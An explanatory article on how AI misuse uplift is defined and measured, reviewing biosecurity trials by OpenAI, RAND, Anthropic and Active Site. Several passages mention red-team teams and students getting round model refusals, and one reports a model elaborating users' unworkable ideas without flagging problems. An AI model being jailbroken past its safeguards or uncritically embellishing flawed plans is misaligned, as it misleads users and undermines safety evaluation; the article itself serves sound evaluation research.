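# AI misuse uplift as a property of a model together with its users

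## What uplift is and how it is measured

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve on a task with an AI model and what comparable people achieve without it. Misuse uplift is uplift on tasks that would help someone cause serious harm, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. Uplift can be zero or even negative, since a person who trusts a model's bad advice may do worse than someone working without it. Researchers measure uplift mainly through randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without the model so that other differences between the groups even out. Such a trial is usually called a "human uplift study". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer because not every study finds that people improve.

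A cheaper method tests the model alone, with exam questions. In a typical result, from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first openly downloadable model, Beam, correctly answered 52% of the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1% for human experts. The report notes that the test does not directly assess how much the model's help would improve a user's experimental work. To benefit from the model's knowledge, a user still has to ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong, and do the lab work.

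Developers care about uplift because their own safety policies refer to it. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic has committed to identifying models that would "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. Paskov and colleagues point out that most existing evaluations compare AI systems with each other and often do not adequately measure what the systems do for their users.

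An uplift trial closes part of that gap, but it raises a difficulty of its own. The same model can give different uplift to different users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts the possible users by their means: lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and their lack of expertise and of practical skill still holds them back; organized groups can pool skills and turn the same information into something they can carry out; states start from such a high level that their relative gain may be small. If this is right, "how much uplift does this model give?" is an incomplete question, much as "how far is Lyon?" is incomplete until somebody says from where. (Whether uplift might still belong to the model, and merely show itself differently in different hands, is a philosophical question, and the arithmetic below does not depend on the answer.)

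### Two outcomes for every user

Statisticians make the idea precise with potential outcomes. A user's type, u, includes everything about them that affects the result, such as training in the field, experience with AI, persistence and money. Y₁(u) is the outcome a user of type u would reach with the model, and Y₀(u) is the outcome the same user would reach without it. The outcome might be a score, or 1 for success and 0 for failure.

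For any single person the uplift is Y₁ minus Y₀, and nobody can observe it. Someone who has done the task with the model cannot go back and do it fresh without. A trial can, however, estimate the mean of that difference among many people of the same type:

t(u) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | u]

E stands for the mean, and the bar means "among users of type u". The quantity t(u) is called the conditional treatment effect. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate, because if chance alone decides who gets the model, the people without it show, on average, what the others would have done without it.

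The average treatment effect is the mean over everybody in the population. If p(u) is the share of the population that belongs to type u, then

average uplift = Σ p(u) × t(u)

In words, the uplift of a population is the uplift of each type, weighted by how common the type is.

Most trials estimate the effect of having access to the model, so their average includes people who hardly used it. People in the group without AI may secretly use it, which usually shrinks the measured difference. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that this was likely to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group cannot easily get the drug. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose adding a third condition to every trial, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, a good result from people with the model could mean that they used their own judgement to get more out of the model, or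 that they copied an answer it would have given anyone.

### One model, two populations

An example shows how much the weights matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a trial gives some task to novices, to people with some training and to experts, and finds these success rates:

| Type of user | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 10% | +8 points | 5.0 |
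| Trained people | 30% | 45% | +15 points | 1.5 |
| Experts | 70% | 65% | −5 points | 0.93 |

In a population of 90% novices, 9% trained people and 1% experts, the uplift is 0.90 × 8 + 0.09 × 15 + 0.01 × (−5), or 8.5 points. In a population of 10% novices, 30% trained people and 60% experts, it is 0.10 × 8 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.60 × (−5), or 2.3 points. The model and its effect on each type of person are the same in both cases, but the different mix of users makes the uplift almost three quarters lower in the second.

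The average uplift can drop further, to exactly zero, in a group with one trained person for every three experts and no novices. The gains and losses cancel, although the model has changed everyone's prospects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an average near zero can hide subgroups with large effects in either direction. A developer who tested only this group and reported only the average could truthfully say that the model gave no uplift.

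If a trial reports t(u) for each type of user, anyone can use the formula to work out the average for another population by putting in that population's shares. This works only if the trial included every type that matters, since a study of novices gives no information about experts. The types must also reflect the traits that affect the result. If all the novices were biology students who used chatbots every day, their 8 points might not apply to novices who had never used one.

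A trial also needs enough people of each type. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Splitting 110 people into three types and two conditions leaves about 18 in each cell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives an illustrative example of a study that is large enough to detect a moderate overall effect but has only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts. So a trial that reports "no significant difference between groups" often provides very little evidence about whether the groups differ.

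A further problem for misuse is that nobody knows the right shares. The relevant population is the people who would actually attempt an attack, and researchers cannot recruit them. They recruit students or professionals instead, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. A plain average also leaves out the consequences of each success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that even a modest improvement for a state, with its specialists, laboratories and proprietary data, could matter more in absolute terms than a larger relative gain for somebody with none of these. Estimating harm would therefore require multiplying each t(u) by the number of people of that type who would try and by the damage one success would do. Both numbers are guesswork at present, which is a good reason to publish the conditional effects rather than a single average that depends on those guesses.

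### What else has to stay fixed

Measured uplift depends on the model version, its safeguards, the interface, the time allowed, the task and the baseline, as well as on the type of user. An uplift figure has a clear meaning only when all of these are known.

Model versions change without notice. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model chosen for a study began refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If that happens halfway through a three-month trial, early and late participants will have used different models under the same name.

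Refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A trial can test the model with its safeguards on, or turn them off to get closer to measuring what a determined user could obtain. Both results are useful, but readers need to be told which one is being reported. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a company publishing only results from safeguarded models may make them look less dangerous than they would be once someone found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards.

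The interface can also hold people back. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), participants used an AI system that took in and produced video, voice and text. Its interface was less refined than those of public chatbots, and this made some of the study's practical problems worse. The paper argues that a "lab assistant" of this kind, able to watch and talk, is probably what a low-skill actor would find most useful. The study's results may therefore understate the uplift from a more polished version.

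A person with a week gets further than a person with an afternoon, but published accounts do not always make clear how much time people had. People also get better at using AI over time. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might do well after six months of learning about it. By then the novice is a different type of user, so the old t(u) no longer applies. Safety decisions often depend on how well people will use AI for a task a few years after a model's release, but another interviewee complained that studies conflate this with how well people use it today.

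A model's uplift can vary a good deal with the task, so a single figure for "CBRN uplift" can hide differences between fields and between kinds of help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) found the most concerning uplift in radiological risk and the least concerning in biological risk. For chemical weapons, its evaluation detected no scientific uplift, but one measure of operational uplift came close to the level that the framework treats as material.

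The last element is the baseline, meaning what the comparison group may use instead of the model. (Paskov and colleagues call this the control condition and keep "baseline" for reference points across studies.) It is often the internet without AI. Some studies allow help from human experts or other software, and some measure what a new model adds to models that people already have. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which addresses the risk that a developer's own staff might misuse an unreleased model, uses publicly available models and other information sources as the baseline. This suits its purpose because an insider can use the public models anyway.

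A moving baseline can hide how much uplift has accumulated. If each of five successive models adds 3 points to a novice's chance of success over the model before it, every report will show an uplift of 3 points, but the novice's chance of success will have risen by 15 points in total. An expert interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* called this a "boiling frog" problem.

### Ratios and differences

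Even with everything fixed, there is more than one way to calculate uplift from two success rates, and the choice can change which group seems to gain most. In the invented example, the success rate rises from 2% to 10% for novices and from 30% to 45% for trained people. Novices gain far more by ratio (5 versus 1.5), but trained people gain more by difference (15 percentage points versus 8). If a hundred people in each group were given the model, there would be 15 extra successes among the trained people and 8 among the novices.

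Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio. They define uplift, U, as the performance of people with the AI divided by the performance of people without it, and they argue that this is easy to grasp and allows comparison between tasks scored in different ways. They give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. In the invented trial, the novices' uplift just reaches 5 and the trained people's is far lower, although the model adds almost twice as many successes among the trained people.

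The difference is the better measure of how many more people could cause harm. Unlike the ratio, it also averages correctly across types of user. In the population of 90% novices, the model raises the overall success rate from 5.2% to 13.7%, a ratio of 2.6, but averaging the ratios for the three types, weighted by their shares of the population, would give 4.6. The ratio is also less reliable for comparing tasks than it looks when the outcome is a score. If people average 20 marks without the model and 40 with it, the ratio is 2. If the examiner then gives everyone 20 extra marks for attending, the ratio falls to 1.5, although nobody's ability has changed.

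The ratio draws attention to people who could not do the task at all without the model. When nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. Their concern is sound, but in a small trial U can become infinite by chance. If novices' true unaided success rate is 2%, a group of 50 will have no successes in about 36% of trials. The simplest protection is to publish both success rates, so that readers can calculate any measure of uplift from them.

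Three statistical terms come up often in the trials. A risk ratio is the probability of success with the model divided by the probability without it ("risk" is a term carried over from medicine). An odds ratio is the odds of success with the model divided by the odds without it, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It lies further from 1 than the risk ratio does, especially when success is common; for the trained people it is 1.9, against a risk ratio of 1.5. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With 100 novices in each group and the invented success rates, the usual approximations give an interval of roughly 1.5 to 14.5 points for the difference in success rates and roughly 1.1 to 22 for the risk ratio. A headline of "five times more likely to succeed" would therefore rest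 on data compatible with anything from almost no effect to a roughly 22-fold increase.

### Other meanings of the word

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares several meanings of "uplift". The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, whether harmful or not. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, has tied uplift studies to what bad actors could do with AI in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which involves no human user. The paper's preferred term is "treatment effect", because "uplift" suggests that the change is upwards. That objection is fair, but "uplift" is too well established in AI policy to drop, and it does little harm as long as studies can still find negative uplift.

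*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls the notion of uplift "not well defined". It gives the example of a low-skill, lone actor with few resources who wants to cause a public disturbance. For this person, uplift might mean being able to complete a laboratory protocol without new equipment and with limited, second-rate reagents. A well-funded team would need another definition because it doesn't have to work with poor supplies.

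In marketing statistics, "uplift modeling" means predicting how much a treatment will change each individual's behaviour, and the term is unrelated to the safety usage. *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025) gives a marketing action as its example of a treatment and recommendation systems as a common use. A shop might use uplift modeling to find customers who would buy only if they got a voucher, so that it doesn't waste vouchers on those who would buy anyway. The mathematics is the same as for t(u), but the purpose is to decide whom to target.

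## Experts and novices planning biological tasks: the OpenAI, RAND and Anthropic trials

Either novices or experts could gain more from a model. Novices know less, so the model can add more, whereas someone who can already write most of a laboratory protocol needs help with only a few gaps. But experts know what to ask next and notice when an answer is wrong. Between 2023 and 2026, RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic ran trials that bear on which group gains more. All of them tested people on written work, such as answering technical questions or drafting a plan, so the results do not show whether the same people could have done the laboratory work.

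A simple formula shows how the two considerations pull against each other. Let b be the share of the available marks that a user would get unaided, and suppose that the model could supply everything that is missing. If the user manages to take up a share c of that help, then

gain = c × (1 − b)

The factor 1 − b is the user's room to gain, and c is their ability to use help. If c is the same for everyone, as it would be if people just copied the model's answer, novices gain most. If c rises with b, novices may not gain most. For illustration, suppose c equals b. A novice who would get 10% unaided then gains 9 percentage points, someone who would get 50% gains 25, and an expert who would get 90% gains 9, so people in the middle gain most. The novice still has the largest relative gain, scoring 1.9 times as high as before, compared with 1.5 times for the person in the middle and 1.1 times for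 the expert. Negative uplift corresponds to a negative c.

### OpenAI's trial of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants, which the company believed was the largest of its kind at the time. (LLM stands for large language model.) Fifty participants had biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty, whom OpenAI called students, had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use GPT-4 as well.

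OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release. Each participant had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and based them on unrelated processes and agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan.

OpenAI measured five outcomes. Expert graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it contained the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out) and innovation (whether it took a new approach). OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how hard they rated the task.

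| Measure | Mean gain of the experts | Mean gain of the students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (out of 10) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness (out of 10) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Innovation scores were low in every group. People with GPT-4 worked no faster than people without it and found the tasks no easier. OpenAI doubted whether the completeness gains were real, because people with a model tend to hand in longer answers, and people searching the web do not always write down every detail they find.

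None of the gains was statistically significant, meaning chance alone could plausibly have produced them. OpenAI required stronger evidence for each comparison because it compared many measures and tasks at once, which makes it more likely that at least one will show a large gain by chance. According to a footnote, the accuracy result would have been significant if OpenAI had examined only total accuracy.

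The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so their gains in accuracy are not directly comparable, although the experts' measured gain was three and a half times the students'. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the standard version with its safeguards on. OpenAI gave the experts the unrestricted version partly because few of them had much experience with language models, and it did not want their results to depend on knowing how to get round refusals. It kept that version inside a secure facility, under supervision.

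The trial therefore filled only two of the four cells that a comparison of users needs:

| Mean gain in accuracy | Standard GPT-4 | Research-only GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | not tested |
| Experts | not tested | 0.88 |

The 0.63-point gap between the groups has two parts: the difference expertise would make if everybody used the research-only version, and the difference between the two versions when students use them. Separating these parts requires knowing how much students would have gained from the research-only version, which OpenAI didn't test. The two effects are confounded because the type of user and the version of the model changed together. Random assignment doesn't help, because it didn't determine which group got which version.

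Refusals could have lowered scores enough to matter. OpenAI found them in 30 of the students' conversations, about 10%, and in only 3 of the experts', about 1% (the counts include a few technical errors). The 25 students with GPT-4 wrote about 125 answers. If each of those 30 conversations affected a different answer, each would have had to lower that answer's accuracy score by 2.6 points to account for the whole gap. That is a large loss, but the graders gave no credit for later steps in a section if an early step was missing, so a refusal that made a student miss an early step could have lowered the score that much. The count also misses subtler losses. Students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round the safeguards, and the research-only version differed in other ways too. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10.

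Other differences between the groups make the comparison even less clear. About half the students used language models every day, which might have helped them. An in-person proctor watched the experts' screens to stop anyone in the internet-only group from using AI. If any students in that group used AI unnoticed, the students' measured gain would have been smaller. The students were also better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

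The experts in the trial asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than the students did, as we would expect if experts are better able to use help. On two of the five tasks, access to GPT-4 raised the students to the level that the experts reached with the internet alone, which shows how much room the students had to improve.

### RAND's teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested teams instead of individuals. They ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers play attackers. Twelve teams of three each wrote a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND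 did not name the models, which date from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a single viability score using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalizes a plan that scores well on one measure and very poorly on the other.

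The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, compared with 3.64 for teams with LLM A and 2.96 for teams with LLM B. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. If neither LLM had any effect, a study like this would produce a gap at least as large as LLM A's 87% of the time, and one at least as large as LLM B's 25% of the time. With twelve teams, the study could reliably detect only changes of about one point or more, so it might have missed a smaller effect in either direction. No plan reached the part of the scale that RAND labelled "satisfactory".

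Every ordinary team mixed several kinds of knowledge, so the main results can't show who gains more. To look into that, RAND added three more teams in the third scenario. Two, the "crimson" cells, had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The third, the "black" cell, was highly experienced with language models and skilled at getting round their safeguards, but had no background in biology or operations.

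| Viability in the third scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Inexperienced team (crimson) | no team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Language-model specialists (black) | no team | no team | 5.24 |

The two inexperienced teams, both working with a model, came last and third from last among all 15. RAND had no inexperienced team working without a model, so these rankings are little direct evidence of what the model added. In the notation of potential outcomes, RAND observed Y₁ (performance with a model) for these users but not Y₀ (performance without one).

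No plan can score below 1, so LLM A can have raised its inexperienced team's score by at most 1.12 points and LLM B by at most 0.25. (The LLM B team's score of 1.25 may be a misprint. RAND separately scored that team 3.00 for biology and 1.25 for operations, which would give a viability of 1.94 and a maximum gain of 0.94.) These teams had the most room to improve of any in the study, but they cannot have improved much. There were only two of them, and both models were weak by later standards, but this is some evidence that inexperienced users couldn't make use of the help.

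The black cell received the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that this was not due to its skill with language models. They found that the team's biology came mostly from careful reading of published research and that its skill at getting round safeguards did not affect the result. The team also worked later than the others, and only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the black cell below the best ordinary team, which scored 5.11.

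The teams' impressions of the models were a poor guide to their results. In the first scenario, the team with LLM B said it was getting the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve ordinary teams. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the LLM B teams may not have checked inaccurate answers, though they lacked the evidence to confirm this. They also concluded that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. However, each cell had only one team, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from that of diligence or luck.

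### Anthropic's trials

Few developers have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a table comparing seven companies, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe how it tested them.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with novices. According to the model's system card (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and others also used a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic contracted the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic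 reports the latter two scores as 1.70 and 2.53 times the internet-only score. All participants made critical errors.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a gain of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and a gain of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was close enough to 2.8 that the company could not rule out the need for stricter protections, and it released the model with them. This caution was reasonable because the groups were small. The system card gives the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If these ranges are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which extends well past 2.8.

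The internet-only score also limited the ratio. Participants averaged 25% without the model, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached a gain of 5 in this trial. The better a group does without the model, the less room it has to gain and the smaller the largest possible ratio.

The later trials tested experts. Anthropic (2025) reported that a group of ten PhD-level biologists working with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a group of eleven with the internet alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a larger version of the same trial. PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus that researchers had already described in print. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which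 would make the procedure fail. Six people worked with the internet alone, ten with Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, working through the task on its own with a wider set of software tools.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Mean critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
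| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but none was complete. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two people wrote protocols with at least four. Anthropic would have treated a mean below 1.8 critical failures as notable.

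In the table, people using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5, so groups this small may not show the benefit of a better model. The Opus 4.5 participants could also spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. Mythos Preview working alone did about as well as the biologists using it. If experts were adding much by asking good questions and catching errors, their protocols should have been better than the model's own. The model had a wider set of tools when it worked alone, which may have made up for the missing human, and there were only five runs. Still, the result does not suggest that a PhD in biology made a large difference to how much the model helped people.

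In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists with access to Mythos Preview each wrote a plan for a catastrophic biological event. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem. When this happens, a user who can't tell that the idea is unworkable gets a longer and more convincing version of it.

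Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test how much Mythos Preview could help an attacker. They had far more relevant expertise than the biologists in the trials, and most used the model to produce plans that they judged to have only narrow gaps. Their median rating of the model's help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Several independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this impression might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble recognizing errors outside their own field. The warning applies to any study that asks users how helpful a model was.

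Anthropic has become less certain in its published judgements about how much newer models help skilled users. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), it concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have the expertise. There is still little human evidence behind such judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a later model's chemical and biological (CB) risk, notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer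 than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons.

### Who gained more

Anthropic's novices scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and its experts scored 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. This seems to support the explanation that novices gain more because they have more room to improve, especially since they had the older model. But the two trials also differed in the task, the marking scheme and the time allowed, each of which can change the ratio. As in OpenAI's trial, the user and the model changed together.

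Comparisons with the other studies are weaker still. OpenAI's gains are points on a 10-point scale for short answers, while RAND's are points on a 9-point scale for team plans after seven weeks, and there is no way to convert between them. The meaning of "expert" also varies across the studies. The PhD-level biologists in Anthropic's trials were experts in biology but beginners at the particular task. Someone with years of experience in similar work might have gained much less, or might have corrected the errors that made their protocols fail.

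The evidence from 2023 models slightly favours the view that ability to use help decides who gains most. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, and RAND's inexperienced teams scored near the bottom even with a model. Neither finding is strong, for the reasons already given. The result for Mythos Preview working on its own suggests that novices could gain more. If a model's protocol is about as good as one a PhD-level biologist produces with its help, a novice could in principle hand in the model's version unchanged. The novice would gain more than the biologist because the novice's unaided score would be lower. Nobody has tested novices on that task, and they might not manage to set the model up as Anthropic's staff did. Still, as models need less guidance, c could plausibly come to depend less on what the user knows, and room to gain would then decide who gains most.

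However, the group that gains most from a model may not produce the best plans. No novice or PhD-level biologist in Anthropic's trials produced a viable plan, and the specialists, who needed the least help, came closest. A model that lifts novices from 25% to 63% may add less danger than one that helps a specialist fix the last few errors, because a single critical error is enough to make a plan fail.

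To separate the user's effect from the model's, a trial would give novices and experts the same task and the same model, and compare each with a similar group using only the internet. It would also need many participants. With four groups of equal size and similar spread, the difference between the novices' gain and the experts' gain has twice the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the average of the two gains, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, and no group in Anthropic's trials had more than twelve people.

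## Novices in a real laboratory: the eight-week Active Site trial

The trials described so far tested what people could write. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest trial of what novices can do at a laboratory bench (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial ran for eight weeks and had 39 four-hour sessions, so each person had up to 156 hours. Seventy-six had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

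Novices could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many of them knew some theory. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to a group. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals should have affected participants less than they affected the students in OpenAI's trial.

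The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three were the core of the trial, because together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol and no lessons on the equipment. They had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try again as often as they liked. The staff who tested their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

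### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Difference (points) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.76 |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | +4 | 0.33 |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% | +14 | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −3 | 0.75 |
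| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 | 0.29 |

P is the probability of a result favouring the AI group at least this strongly if AI made no difference. Researchers usually require a P below 0.05. Only cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive, came close, with success rates of 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the other (P = 0.059). If the five tasks were independent and AI had no effect, at least one P value this low would turn up about a quarter of the time. The gap in cell culture was wider among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025), but excluding dropouts loses some of the protection of random assignment. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only benefit. This roughly halves the P value when the AI group is ahead, and it is an awkward choice when a model might make people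 perform worse.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). AI access is therefore more likely to help than not, but the trial can't rule out that it slightly lowers the chance of success. The result counts strongly against the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example.

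People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. (The nonprofit's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) The steps depend on each other, since anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. But the pattern appeared in all four tasks, and the estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96% in each. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

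### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio |
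|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much the AI would help them. The virologists, who know the work best, overestimated the novices most, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is to begin. However, their medians imply the smallest relative gain from AI of the groups in the table, a ratio that matches Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. The superforecasters' ratio of 2.0 also lies within that estimate's interval (0.69 to 2.35), so the trial doesn't show which group judged the uplift best. The groups of forecasters were also small, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between them are noisy.

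The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also asked them to suppose that a later trial found a 25% success rate for people with AI and 5% for those without. The median estimate of outbreak risk was then 0.7%. The forecasters therefore treated novices' success in the lab as evidence of danger, but a fivefold increase in that success only about doubled their estimate of the risk.

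### A task can be too hard or too easy

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With 150 people, the trial would have had 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. At the actual success rates, the power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks was only about 36%.

Doubling the odds of success changes the success rate most when the starting rate is near 50%. It raises a rate of 50% to 67%, a gain of 17 points, but raises 5% to 9.5% and 90% to 95%, gains of about 5 points. A given benefit is therefore easiest to detect when about half the comparison group succeeds. This may be why cell culture stands out in the results. The odds of success there were about 1.8 times as high with AI, but they were also about 1.6 times as high for producing the virus and for measuring RNA, where so few people succeeded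 that a similar benefit is hard to distinguish from chance.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a standard three-day procedure for making harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five used only the internet, and five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed all three days. If the model made no difference, chance would still give the AI group a lead this large about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it, so the gap had halved. A final test confirmed that two people without AI and three with it had produced the protein.

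The pilot's researchers concluded that their task had too little "resolution". They argue that if most of the comparison group can finish, an experiment can't show uplift even where it exists. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which partly explains why people succeeded without AI. The researchers propose making such tasks harder with short deadlines, missing materials or mislabelled samples, ideally so that almost nobody succeeds without AI. That advice suits a model that helps a great deal, but the eight-week trial, where almost nobody succeeded with AI either, shows the risk of making the task too hard when a model helps only a little.

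The baseline in a real attack also depends on the attacker. Someone who can keep trying for a year is more like the Los Alamos participants on their second attempt than on their first, and the model may then mainly affect how soon the attacker succeeds.

### Which novices gained

The participants differed a good deal in ability. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people assembled the DNA, including five of the nine who produced the virus. This overlap arose partly because some people dropped out and so failed at everything. But people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning also had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture.

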